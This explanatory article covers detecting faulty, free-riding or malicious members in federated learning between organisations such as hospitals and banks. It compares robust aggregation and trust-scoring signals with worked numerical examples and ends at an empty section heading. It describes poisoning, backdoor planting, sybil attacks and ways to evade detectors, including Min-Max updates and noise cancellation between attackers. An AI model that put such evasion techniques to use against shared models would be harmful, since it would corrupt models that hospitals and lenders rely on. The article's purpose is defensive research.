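# Trust and reputation scoring to detect abnormal members in federated learning between organisations

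## Federated learning among organisations and the ways a member can go wrong

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for models trained on mobile phones. Organisations have since adopted the method where confidentiality or the law prevents them from pooling records. Hospitals use it for diagnostic models, and banks use it for fraud detection.

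Because each hospital keeps its data to itself, nobody outside can inspect what it trained on. If its contribution harms the shared model, the other members' only evidence is that contribution and the hospital's past behaviour. Trust and reputation mechanisms use this evidence to score each participant, then reduce or end the influence of those that score badly. However, an honest hospital with unusual patients can also score badly.

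### One round of training

An organisation taking part is a *member* (papers often say "client" or "silo"), and the server or body that runs the training is the *coordinator*. Training proceeds in *rounds*. The coordinator sends every member the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each member trains the model on its own data and calculates the resulting change in the parameters, called its *update*. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

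McMahan and colleagues called this procedure federated averaging. Members with more data count for more, so the shared model changes by

(N₁u₁ + N₂u₂ + … + Nₙuₙ) / N

where uₖ is the update of member k, Nₖ is the number of records it trained on, and N is the total number of records.

*FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022) assembles seven medical datasets that keep their natural divisions, mostly by hospital, with two to six members each. One holds 740 heart-disease records from four hospitals. The example below uses record counts from *FLamby* and invented updates for a single parameter.

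| Hospital | Records | Weight | Update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleveland | 303 | 40.9% | +0.10 |
| Hungary | 261 | 35.3% | +0.12 |
| Switzerland | 46 | 6.2% | +0.20 |
| Long Beach | 130 | 17.6% | +0.08 |

The weighted average is +0.110. If a software fault at Long Beach changes its update to −2.00, the average becomes −0.256. The parameter then moves in the wrong direction and more than twice as far, although Long Beach holds under a fifth of the records. Even the smallest member, the Swiss hospital, could drag the average to −0.50 by sending −9.61. Plain averaging doesn't limit how far one member can move the result, which is why a single bad member can manipulate it, as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) notes. Smaller faults are harder to notice. If Long Beach gets only the sign wrong and sends −0.08, the average falls to +0.082 and training continues, slightly worse.

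### Named organisations and anonymous phones

Much of the research on bad members grew out of federated learning on phones, which differs from federated learning between organisations in ways that matter for scoring. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts a phone system at up to ten billion devices. A given phone will probably take part only once in a training task, and the coordinator has no identifier for recognising it later, so it can't keep a running score for each phone. The same survey describes systems between organisations as having 2 to 100 members, each with a known identity and most of them present in every round, so the coordinator can build a track record for each member.

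It also gives each member more influence on the result. Avent and colleagues observe that an attacker with one client may have an insignificant effect among phones but an enormous one among organisations. The defender's mistakes matter more too. Wrongly filtering out ten phones out of a thousand does almost no harm, but wrongly filtering out one of the four hospitals above loses between 6% and 41% of the records and marks a named institution as suspect in front of its partners. In what follows, a *false accusation* means that the mechanism flags, marks down or removes an honest member as abnormal.

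The consequences of such an accusation depend partly on contracts. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who build, study or use these systems, mostly in healthcare and finance. All of them described projects that run under legal contracts, with penalties for violations, and every deployment had one trusted coordinator. A contract does not stop a bad update, but it gives the other members a legal way to retaliate afterwards.

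The interviews also suggest that organisations quarrel over data volume. When interviewees discussed unequal data, they often worried that members with the least data gain the most from the shared model, which larger members find unfair. Hardly anyone used algorithms that estimate each member's contribution. Organisations therefore have little practical experience of scoring in the setting where a reputation score would have the most serious consequences.

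### Faults, free-riders and attackers

*Abnormal* here means departing from what the others expect of a member, for whatever reason, and many of the reasons are innocent. Avent and colleagues judge that failures without malice generally do less damage than attacks but may well be more common. One example they give is a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels of every image. An engineer in a company's own data centre would notice this bug by opening a few images, but the coordinator in federated learning cannot open the members' images.

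A member can also run working software on bad data. For example, a hospital might take its labels from billing codes and get many of them wrong. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) simulates poor data with ten members, one of which trains on images with added noise, rotation or blurring. The method measures how far each member's model diverges from the shared one. Divergence was clearly higher for the member with altered images and stayed low and stable for the other nine. This is a clear-cut case, though. The paper defines its target as a member whose data distribution deviates from the rest and may harm training, and a children's hospital among general hospitals would meet the first half of that definition even if its data were accurate.

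A *free-rider* takes the shared model and contributes nothing. It could skip the training and return the model it received with a little random noise added. This mostly dilutes the average update. If Cleveland in the table sent an update of zero, the average would shrink from +0.110 to +0.069 but still point in the right direction. Among competitors, the unfairness may matter more than the lost accuracy. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) studies free-riding between organisations, and its detection method checks every member anew in each round.

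In false reporting, a member lies about the figures it sends with its update. Federated averaging relies on each member's own count of its records, so a member can inflate that count to gain weight, as *Federated Learning* (2021), a signal processing survey, points out. If the Swiss hospital claims 4,600 records instead of 46, its weight rises from 6% to 87%, and the average goes from +0.110 to +0.187 even though its update is unchanged. Members can also misstate how well the model fits their data. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), a malicious member starts to manipulate its reported loss (the model's error on its own data) after a warm-up period, which produces abrupt spikes. A member that changed its reported loss smoothly would presumably be harder to detect.

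*Poisoning* is deliberate corruption of the training data or the model update. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training records and lets the training software run as usual. The simplest version is *label flipping*, such as recording sick patients as healthy. In model update poisoning, the attacker directly sets the numbers in the update to any values it chooses. Because poisoned data also alter the update, Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model update poisoning.

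A malicious member may aim to ruin the model in general or to plant a *backdoor*, an error that appears only on chosen inputs. For example, a model with a backdoor might classify green cars as birds but be accurate on everything else. Backdoors can be hard to detect by scoring members. Avent and colleagues describe a study in which compromising 10% of the phones was enough to plant a backdoor despite anomaly detectors on the server, because the poisoned updates looked and largely behaved like ordinary ones.

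### The honest member with unusual data

The Swiss hospital in the table is a real example of the opposite problem, a member that looks abnormal although nothing is wrong with it. According to *heart disease.names*, the file that documents the original data, only 8 of the hospital's 123 patients had no heart disease, against 164 of 303 at Cleveland. (The table has only 46 records for it because Cyffers and colleagues removed incomplete ones.) When they measured the statistical distances between the four hospitals, the Swiss one came out as an outsider, which they found logical because it specialises in major heart disease.

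If Cleveland dishonestly relabelled 144 of its 164 healthy patients as ill, its share of healthy patients would fall to between 6% and 7%, about the same as the Swiss hospital's. Label counts alone would not distinguish the label-flipper from the specialist. The link between symptoms and diagnosis will sometimes reveal the flipped labels. But Cyffers and colleagues also found that the Swiss and Hungarian hospitals were only moderately far apart in their patients' features while having the largest gap in labels of any pair. Flipped labels also produce fairly similar patients with very different diagnoses.

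Differences in size also make faulty members harder to identify. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) uses the fact that an honest member's update deviates from the true direction by an amount that shrinks with the square root of its number of records. With 46 records against Cleveland's 303, the Swiss update should deviate about 2.6 times as far by chance alone, before counting any differences between their patients. By this reasoning, a large member whose update is far from the others is probably faulty, but distance alone cannot show whether a small member is.

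### Heterogeneous data and the Dirichlet parameter

Data are *heterogeneous* when their make-up differs between members. Papers write "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed". Avent and colleagues list five ways in which this happens, which translate easily to hospitals:

- The patients differ, for example in age.
- The diagnoses occur at different rates, as in Switzerland.
- The same disease looks different, perhaps because of another scanner.
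- The same findings lead to a different diagnosis, because local conventions differ.
- Some hospitals simply have far more records.

Real collections divided by organisation are scarce, so researchers usually take one public dataset and deal it out unequally to imaginary members. The common tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each member's mix of classes q from Dir(αp), where p is the overall mix and α, the *concentration parameter*, sets how closely members follow it. As α grows without limit, all members have the same mix. As α approaches zero, each member holds a single class. **Smaller α means more unequal data.**

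For two equally common classes, the standard deviation of a member's share of one class is 0.5/√(α+1). At α = 100 this is 5 percentage points, so every member's data is split almost evenly between the classes. At α = 0.1 it is 48 points, out of a maximum of 50, and most members have data almost entirely from one class.

The same α can produce different splits in different papers. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so with ten equal classes, α = 1 gives each class 0.1. A paper that gives every class the full α = 1 gets a much more even split.

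Inequality of this kind does harm even when every member is honest. In the most skewed settings that Hsu and colleagues tried, with 100 simulated members, federated averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy on a ten-class image task. Changing how the coordinator applies the updates raised this to 76.9%. Inequality also makes screening less accurate. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (2026) finds that its mechanism keeps fewer honest members at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.5, where the data are less unequal. The overall acceptance rates do not show whether the rejected honest members were mainly those with skewed labels or little data, which is what organisations would most want to know.

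Dirichlet splits mostly imitate unequal rates of diagnosis, the second item in the list. Cyffers and colleagues warn that such splits may not capture the complexity of real differences, such as how each hospital stains and scans its tissue samples. A mechanism that does not flag honest members at α = 0.1 has passed a test of label skew, but it may still flag an honest hospital that uses a new scanner.

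### Limiting a member's influence and naming it

Let n be the number of members and f the number that are faulty. A faulty member is *Byzantine*, a term from distributed computing, if it may send any values at all. The term describes a worst case, whatever the motive. *FNBench* (2025), a benchmark for training with wrong labels, also counts members with many mislabelled records as Byzantine. Most defences assume that f is less than n/2, so four hospitals can tolerate at most one faulty member. Limiting the number of faulty members may not be enough. The Huber-loss paper also limits the share of records they hold, and Cleveland, one of four members, holds 41% of the records.

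One family of defences, *robust aggregation*, replaces the average with a method that limits the effect of extreme values. The coordinator can take the median of the updates for each parameter, or a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. It can also use Krum, which picks the one member's model that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.

In the round in which Long Beach sent −2.00, the four values are −2.00, +0.10, +0.12 and +0.20. Their median is +0.11, almost what the honest average would have been. The trimmed mean is also +0.11, because it discards −2.00 and +0.20. But +0.20 was the honest update from the Swiss hospital, which nobody has accused of anything. Avent and colleagues see a general tension between robustness and fairness, since methods that discard values far from the median can treat unusual participants as noise.

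With robust aggregation, the coordinator also does not know which member to contact. *Detection* identifies the member, so that somebody can fix the bug at Long Beach or invoke the contract, but a mistake means falsely accusing a particular organisation. Detection is also harder under *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of many updates, because the coordinator cannot inspect individual ones. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) tries to recover scores for individual members under that restriction. Another approach is group testing, which compares the sums of overlapping groups.

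Detection usually starts from a *round score*, a number for how normal or useful one member's update looks in one round. A *reputation* combines a member's round scores over time. The literature uses "trust score" for either. *FedAgain* (2026), a method for identifying kidney stones in endoscope images, describes itself as a dynamic reputation system. In its worked example, one member has a loss of 0.25 and a divergence of 0.8, and another has a loss of 0.5 and a divergence of 0.6. The first gets 50% more influence on the next model, which fits a weight inversely proportional to loss times divergence (0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5). All these figures come from a single round, so the result is a round score as defined here. The loss-trend method also uses some information from earlier rounds, because it keeps a flagged member at reduced weight for several rounds.

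The coordinator does not have to do all the scoring. *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Tariq, Serhani and colleagues, 2023) describes trust as the assurance one node in a network has in another. A member may have reason to doubt the coordinator as well as other members. In this setting, "multi-agent" refers to several organisations and software components that score one another.

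## What to measure in a member's update

Whoever does the scoring can use this round's updates, the updates from earlier rounds and perhaps a small dataset of their own. Researchers have derived about half a dozen signals from this material. The signals differ in which abnormalities they catch and which honest members they might wrongly flag.

### Distance from the other updates

An update with a million parameters is a point in a million-dimensional space, so the coordinator can measure the distance between two updates. This distance, ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding parameters.

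The obvious score adds up a member's squared distances to all the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that two colluding attackers can defeat it. One sends an absurdly remote update, which drags the centre of the group away from the honest members. The other sends an update at exactly that displaced centre and gets the best score of all. Their alternative, Krum, counts only a member's nearest neighbours:

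sᵢ = the sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ

As before, n is the number of members and f the number that may be faulty. A low score indicates a normal update. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, while a variant called Multi-Krum drops the f updates with the highest scores and averages the rest.

For the four heart-disease hospitals with f = 1, each score is the squared distance to a single neighbour. (Krum's guarantee would need at least five members here, but the arithmetic is the same.)

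| Hospital | Honest update | Krum score, all honest | Krum score, Long Beach sends −2.00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleveland | +0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Hungary | +0.12 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Switzerland | +0.20 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| Long Beach | +0.08 | 0.0004 | 4.41 |

The software fault at Long Beach is easy to detect. But in the round without a fault, the Swiss specialist has the worst score by a factor of 16, and Multi-Krum drops it, because Multi-Krum drops f members in every round even if none is faulty.

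Blanchard and colleagues considered a different setting, in which the members were machines that all drew random samples from the same data, so honest updates differed only by chance. In their introduction, they list "biases in the way the data samples are distributed" among the practical causes of Byzantine failures, so the Swiss hospital would count as a failure by their definition.

Later experiments measured how much this reduces accuracy when members' data differ. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, split images of colorectal cancer tissue unequally among 40 simulated members. With no attacker present, plain averaging misclassified 10% of test images and Krum 24%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 16% and 54%. Some of Krum's extra error comes from using one update and discarding the rest, so these figures overstate the harm Krum would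 do if used only as a score. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tested Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates. It still removed honest members when their updates varied more than the attackers' did.

A simpler distance signal is ‖uᵢ − m‖, where m is the *coordinate-wise median*, the vector made up of each parameter's median. It requires no guess at f and only one distance per member, and a coordinator can explain it to a hospital in a sentence. However, the Swiss hospital still stands out, because the median of the four honest updates is +0.11 and Switzerland lies 0.09 from it, while nobody else lies more than 0.03 away.

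### Turning a distance into a score

The coordinator can only interpret a member's distance by comparing it with the usual range. Suppose that six hospitals' updates are at distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 4.0 from the median update. The textbook z-score subtracts the mean (1.67) and divides by the standard deviation (1.15), which gives the last hospital a score of only 2.0. The score is this low because the outlier itself raises both the mean and the standard deviation.

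In a group of n members, no member can score more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean, however extreme its update. This limit is 2.04 for six members and 2.85 for ten. The common rule of flagging members more than three standard deviations above the mean will therefore never flag anyone in a group of ten or fewer.

The *robust z-score* replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median of the members' distances from the median:

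z = (d − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. For the six hospitals:

1. The median lies halfway between 1.2 and 1.3, at 1.25.
2. The deviations from 1.25 are 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 2.75. Their median, the MAD, is 0.15.
3. The last hospital scores (4.0 − 1.25) / (1.4826 × 0.15) = 12.4. The other five score between −1.1 and +0.7.

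A specialist hospital with perfectly accurate data could produce the distance of 4.0 that gives a score of 12.4. Chance alone would almost never produce that score on a bell curve, but the bell curve describes members that differ only by chance. Size alone could account for much of the distance. Because the Swiss hospital has 46 records, its update should be about 2.6 times as far out as Cleveland's. If Cleveland's distance were 1.25, Switzerland's would be about 3.2 from size alone, for a score of almost 9. Its patients' unusually severe disease could account for the remaining 0.8.

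The score also depends on how closely the other members agree. If the first five distances were 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.2, the median would still be 1.25, but the MAD would be 0.55 and the same update at 4.0 would score 3.4. A specialist hospital therefore gets its highest score when the other hospitals are similar to each other. The robust z-score is good for finding the member that differs most, but it doesn't explain the difference.

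### Direction

An update also has a direction, meaning the proportions in which it changes the parameters. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*:

cᵢ = (uᵢ · r) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖r‖)

Here r is a reference update, and uᵢ · r is the sum of the products of their corresponding parameters. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If Long Beach has its sign wrong and sends −0.08 instead of +0.08, the cosine between its update and any other hospital's is −1, even though its update is small.

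The main question is where to get the reference update. In FLTrust, the coordinator collects a small clean dataset, about 100 examples, and trains on it in each round as a member would to produce the reference update r. Each member's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and r, or zero if that is negative. The coordinator then rescales every member's update to the length of r and averages them, weighted by trust score.

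Because the reference comes from outside the group, FLTrust does not need an honest majority. On evenly distributed handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues got 4% error with 60% of the members malicious and colluding, the same as plain averaging without an attack. With 20% malicious, FLTrust's error under the attacks meant to ruin the model stayed within 4 percentage points of plain averaging without an attack on all six datasets. When they left out the step that sets negative scores to zero, the attacks pushed the error to about 90%.

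Members are at risk when the coordinator's examples do not cover their data. Suppose a model has two parameters and the reference update is (1, 0). A member that sends (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8. A member that sends (−0.1, 1) has a cosine of −0.1 and therefore no influence, yet it might be the only hospital whose patients have the disease that the second parameter helps to recognise. Cao and colleagues say that FLTrust works as long as the reference data do not differ too much from the members' data overall, but one member's data can still differ too much when that condition holds.

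Recent work suggests that 100 reference examples are too few when members' data differ a lot. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, divided handwritten digits among 100 members with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. FLTrust matched their own method only with more than 2,000 reference examples, over three times what an average member held. They were promoting a rival method, but it is plausible that FLTrust needs more examples when members differ more. The coordinator of a hospital network would struggle to find 2,000 representative patients without asking the members for them.

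### Size

The length ‖uᵢ‖ is the signal that takes the least computation. It reveals crashes, runaway training and attackers who enlarge an update so that it survives the averaging. In the backdoor attack that Cao and colleagues tested, each malicious member multiplied its update by the total number of members. Against FLTrust without its rescaling step, this attack raised the error on handwritten digits from 5% to 94%. The direction check was still in place, but it could not detect the enlargement because multiplying an update by a positive number does not change its direction.

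Fung and colleagues point out that an update's size depends on settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the model, and the coordinator may not control those settings. An honest hospital whose engineers chose a higher learning rate, or ran more passes over the data, would look like an attacker if the coordinator judged updates by size. It therefore makes more sense to rescale every update to the same length than to accuse members who send large ones. Nobody then gains from inflating an update, and the coordinator doesn't have to decide whether the inflation was deliberate.

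FLTrust's rescaling also enlarges small updates, on the theory that these more often come from honest members. It would enlarge a free-rider's random noise to full size too, but in a model with many parameters, random noise is nearly at right angles to any reference, so its trust score would be close to zero. FLTrust ignores record counts, so a member gains nothing by lying about its own. But at equal trust scores, Cleveland's 303 records carry no more weight than the Swiss hospital's 46.

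### Performance on test data

Distance and direction measure oddity. A coordinator with trusted data can measure harm instead, by applying one member's update to the shared model and checking whether the model improves. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an early example called Zeno, which scores an update by

L(w) − L(w + uᵢ) − a penalty for large updates

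where w is the shared model and L is its loss on the trusted data. If the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.66, the member earns 0.04 before the penalty. The coordinator then keeps the n − f members with the best scores.

An update's effect on test loss is the fairest signal for an unusual member, provided that the test data include cases like that member's. For example, a member that specialises in severe heart disease may send an update that looks odd but improves diagnosis of the disease. The update will score well on a test set with enough severe cases, but it may increase the loss on a test set of general patients, which would make the member look harmful.

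Backdoors tend to pass this test because they are designed to change the model's answers only when a hidden trigger is present. Cao and colleagues combined updates by plain averaging, with uneven data and 20 of 100 members planting a backdoor. The shared model misread only 2% of ordinary digits, compared with 4% without any attack, but it gave the attackers' chosen answer on every image with the trigger.

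A coordinator without test data can fall back on the loss that members calculate themselves. Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino (2024), in *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning*, define an anomaly score as

Aᵢ = (1 + own loss) / (1 + lowest loss in the group)

If the lowest loss is 0.2, a member with a loss of 0.8 scores (1 + 0.8) / (1 + 0.2) = 1.5. In one experiment, ten members trained a digit classifier, and the first layer of two members' models was tampered with. The tampered members' losses stood out, and removing those members gave 98.0% accuracy on uneven data after ten rounds, compared with 92.3% for plain averaging.

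The experiment was a weak test for false accusations because it included two obvious faults but no honest member with difficult cases, whose loss would also be high. The suggested thresholds, the mean or the median of the scores, are also severe, since about half of any group lies above its median. A malicious member can avoid detection by reporting a low loss.

### Consistency with the member's own past

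The signals so far compare a member with other members or with outside data. Organisations usually take part in every round, so a coordinator can also compare each member's update with its earlier ones. This suits specialists because it doesn't flag a hospital whose updates are unusual in the same way every month.

FLDetector, from 2022, predicts a member's next update from its last one:

ûᵢ(t) = uᵢ(t − 1) + H · (w(t) − w(t − 1))

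The matrix H, which is the same for all members, estimates how updates change as the shared model changes. A member's suspicion score is the normalised distance between its predicted and actual updates, averaged over several rounds.

In *KeTS*, Gangwal and colleagues drop the prediction and measure the change directly:

dᵢ = (1 − c) + ‖uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(t − 1)‖

where c is the cosine between the member's two latest updates. Every member starts with a trust score of 1 and loses 0.1 × dᵢ per round. If c is negative, the trust score drops straight to zero and the member never takes part again.

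A third method, FLANDERS, comes from Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*. It arranges the members' models from one round in a table, with one column per member, and forecasts the next table as

Θ̂(t) = A · Θ(t − 1) · B

Matrix A captures how parameters influence one another, and matrix B captures how members influence one another. The coordinator estimates both from recent rounds, using a sample of 500 parameters to keep the calculation manageable. A member's score is the distance between its column in the forecast and the model it sends. A new member has no history, so FLANDERS measures its distance from the current shared model, which brings back the problem of the unusual newcomer.

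Gabrielli and colleagues compared FLANDERS with FLDetector on four image datasets, with 100 members, 20 of them malicious in each round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. *Precision* is the share of accused members that are malicious. FLDetector's precision was about 0.2 under every attack, the same as picking members at random, so about four in five accused members were honest. FLANDERS had perfect precision against three of the four attacks. Against the fourth, its precision was 0.13 on handwritten digits, which is worse than random, 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on a harder photograph set.

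The experiment drew a new set of malicious members in every round, whereas FLDetector averages over past rounds because it is designed for members that misbehave persistently. A hospital with a software fault would do so, and FLDetector might therefore do better among organisations than this test suggests. The result for FLANDERS is probably too favourable. Its precision equalled its *recall* (the share of malicious members it caught) in every case, which can only happen if it flags exactly as many members as are malicious. It was in effect given the right number, which no real coordinator knows.

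FLANDERS also fails against an attacker who can reproduce its forecasts, because the attacker can send the forecast itself and score better than members who train honestly. On handwritten digits, this attack reduced accuracy to 65% with FLANDERS, compared with 78% for plain averaging. The attacker had to know which parameters the coordinator had sampled, which Gabrielli and colleagues consider unrealistic. When the attacker had to guess them, FLANDERS did about as well as plain averaging.

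Measuring consistency does not detect a member that is wrong from the start and stays wrong. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping will look benign under their method, because an unchanging set of bad labels produces consistent updates. They suggest adding a median or trimmed mean to deal with it.

An honest member is at risk when it changes, perhaps because it bought a new scanner, merged with another hospital or corrected a mistake. In one experiment, attackers switched to honest updates halfway through training, and the change reduced their trust scores to zero. That may be acceptable for attackers, but the rule would also penalise Long Beach for correcting a mistake. If a sign error had made Long Beach send −0.08, and it then fixed the bug and sent +0.08, the cosine between the two updates would be −1 and the rule would expel it permanently.

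### Likeness between members

Attackers who pursue the same goal tend to send similar updates. Fung and colleagues built FoolsGold on this observation to defend against *sybils*, fake members that a single attacker creates to gain influence. In their demonstration of the attack, ten honest members each held the images of one digit. Two sybils with images of 1 labelled as 7 were enough to make the shared model classify 96% of 1s as 7s.

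FoolsGold works in five steps:

1. Add up each member's updates over all rounds so far, because two sybils may differ by chance in any one round. (In most of their experiments, Fung and colleagues left this step out and compared single rounds.)
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of members, and note each member's highest value, vᵢ.
3. "Pardon" members that merely resemble a sybil. If vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, multiply the similarity between i and j by vᵢ/vⱼ when scoring member i.
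4. Give each member the weight 1 − (its highest remaining similarity), rescaled so that the largest weight is 1.
5. Push the weights towards 0 or 1 with a logarithmic function.

Because of the last step, a member with a similarity above about 0.62 loses all its influence, while one with a similarity below about 0.38 keeps all of it. These thresholds apply at the default setting when at least one member resembles no other.

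FoolsGold gets better as the number of attackers grows, and it withstood 990 sybils against ten honest members. It did worst against a single attacker, because there was no other attacker's update for it to match. In one such test, on network-intrusion records, it penalised an honest member as if that member were colluding with the attacker. Attackers who know the method can also hide their similarity. One adds random noise to its update and another subtracts the same noise, so that the two updates look different but their sum is unchanged.

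Among organisations, the honest members most at risk of losing influence are two hospitals with similar patients and equipment, such as branches of the same chain. Pardoning does not protect them if each is the other's closest match, because vᵢ and vⱼ are then equal, the ratio is 1 and the similarity is unchanged. Fung and colleagues tested honest members with identically distributed data and kept the attack's success below 1%, but that figure measures successful attacks, not how many honest members lost influence. Fake members are also a smaller threat among organisations than among phones, because each organisation has signed a contract under its own name.

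**Distance signals such as Krum's can wrongly flag a member with unusual data, while likeness signals such as FoolsGold's can wrongly flag members with similar data.** The coordinator's choice between the two therefore affects whether the Swiss specialist or the two branches of the chain are more likely to be wrongly flagged, and it should depend on the make-up of the group. Fung and colleagues' main experiments gave each honest member data for only one digit, which was close to ideal for FoolsGold and about as bad as possible for Multi-Krum. A group of general hospitals with much the same patients would favour Multi-Krum instead.

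### Using several signals together

Most of these methods already combine measurements or need to be paired with another method. FLTrust checks an update's direction and removes the effect of its size, and *KeTS* combines change in direction with change in distance. Fung and colleagues recommend pairing FoolsGold with a method such as Multi-Krum that can catch a lone attacker. FLANDERS has no history in the first round, so it needs a robust aggregation rule to get started.

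A coordinator that combines signals can catch a wider range of abnormalities if it flags a member on a single alarm, or make fewer false accusations if it requires two. Requiring two helps less when the signals are not independent. Two independent signals that each flagged an honest member in 5% of rounds would both flag it in only 0.25%, but a specialist's update is odd in distance and direction for the same reason, so those two alarms will often coincide.

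CustodianFL uses two stages to avoid interfering when nothing is wrong. Han, Wu and colleagues presented it in February 2026 in *Kick Bad Guys Out! Conditionally Activated Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning*. They argue that attacks are rare in practice and that methods such as Krum and FoolsGold harm honest members in every round without an attack.

In the first stage, the coordinator calculates the cosine between each member's model and two references, the last shared model and the same member's previous accepted model. If every cosine is above a threshold, it averages the models as usual. Han and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 correctly recognised the presence or absence of an attack at least 93% of the time. If any cosine falls below the threshold, the second stage begins. The coordinator measures every model's distance from the last shared model and removes those further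 away than

mean + λ × standard deviation

Han and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.5 to 3 and got the best results at 0.5. They describe their method as applying the three-standard-deviations rule, but the best λ was much lower because they tested it on a small group of ten members, four of them malicious. If four members in ten lie equally far out, they raise the mean and the standard deviation so much that each is at most 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and a λ of 1.5 would miss all four.

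A λ of 0.5 is harsh on honest members. On a bell curve, which the method assumes, 31% of values lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean. Han and colleagues formally prove only that the share is below about 70%. The second stage also examines all members, including those that passed the first, so a fault at Long Beach could trigger the check that removes the Swiss hospital, if the fault is too small to raise the mean much. The second stage always runs in the first round, when there is no history, and ten honest hospitals could expect to lose about three updates in that round.

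In the strongest test of CustodianFL, where attackers sent random models, it removed all the malicious models and no honest ones. The outliers were so extreme that they moved the threshold far from the honest members. For label flipping, which is harder to detect, Han and colleagues raised λ to 2 and made one member in ten malicious. Using the median and MAD would reduce the need for such adjustments, because four outliers among ten members barely change either. The two-stage design is sensible, and a coordinator could keep it while replacing the formula in the second stage.

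### Harm that stays within the normal range

A capable attacker will study these signals and keep its update just within their normal range. In the *Min-Max* attack, which the *KeTS* experiments include, the malicious member moves its update in a harmful direction until its greatest distance from any other update equals the greatest distance between any two honest updates. By that measure, the malicious update is no more abnormal than the most unusual honest one.

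Attackers can therefore deviate further in diverse groups. The largest gap between honest updates is 0.04 among Cleveland, Hungary and Long Beach. Adding the Swiss hospital raises it to 0.12, so an attacker could go three times as far without standing out. A tighter threshold would restrict the attacker but also exclude the Swiss hospital. No distance threshold avoids this trade-off, because the attacker chooses its distance after seeing how much distance the honest members need.

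A member's update can also do harm that nobody measures. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) studies *fairness poisoning* among lenders, in which a malicious bank trains a model to treat two groups of applicants as differently as possible while keeping its overall accuracy normal. Test accuracy will not reveal this attack, and distance might do so only if the bias moves the parameters more than ordinary differences between banks do. *Fairis* cites an earlier study in which a single malicious member increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%.

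Their remedy is to have each member report Fₖ, the gap between groups in how often the model correctly approves good applicants, on a scale from 0 (fair) to 1. The member's weight is proportional to η − Fₖ, where η is slightly above 1. If one bank has a gap of 0.85 and two others have gaps of 0.30, then with η = 1.01 the first bank would get 10% of the weight instead of a third. In tests on Taiwanese credit data, the method cut a stealthy attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with equal weighting.

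This approach assumes, however, that members report their gaps honestly, and a bank that is secretly biasing the model has a strong incentive to lie. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also found that the approach gave no protection when the honest banks were already unfair, because the attacker then did not stand out. An honest bank with few applicants from a minority group could report a large gap by chance, and its update would then receive less weight.

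The table compares the signals as they apply to one round or a short history. None of the experiments above included free-riders, so the entries in the free-rider column come from the formulas. No signal has an entry for inflated record counts, because a false count leaves the update itself unchanged.

| Signal | Large fault or random values | Flipped labels | Free-riding | Backdoor | Several members colluding | Honest member most at risk |
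| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from other updates | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Fails if they form a tight cluster | Specialist or small member |
| Direction against trusted data | Yes, unless only the size is wrong | Usually | Usually, if it sends noise | Often, if combined with rescaling | Yes, even a majority | Member whose cases the trusted data lack |
| Size | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if the update is tiny | Only if enlarged | Only if enlarged | Member with a higher learning rate or more training |
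| Performance on trusted test data | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, as a lack of improvement | No | Yes, if they reduce accuracy | Specialist whose cases the test set lacks |
| Consistency with own past | Yes, unless the fault is constant | Only if it starts midway | Yes, if the noise is new each round | Untested here | Yes, if their updates are erratic | Member that changes equipment or fixes a bug |
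| Likeness between members | Only if several share it | Only if several flip the same labels | Only if several send the same update | Only if several plant the same one | Yes | Two members with similar data |

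## How far a few unlike members can be compared

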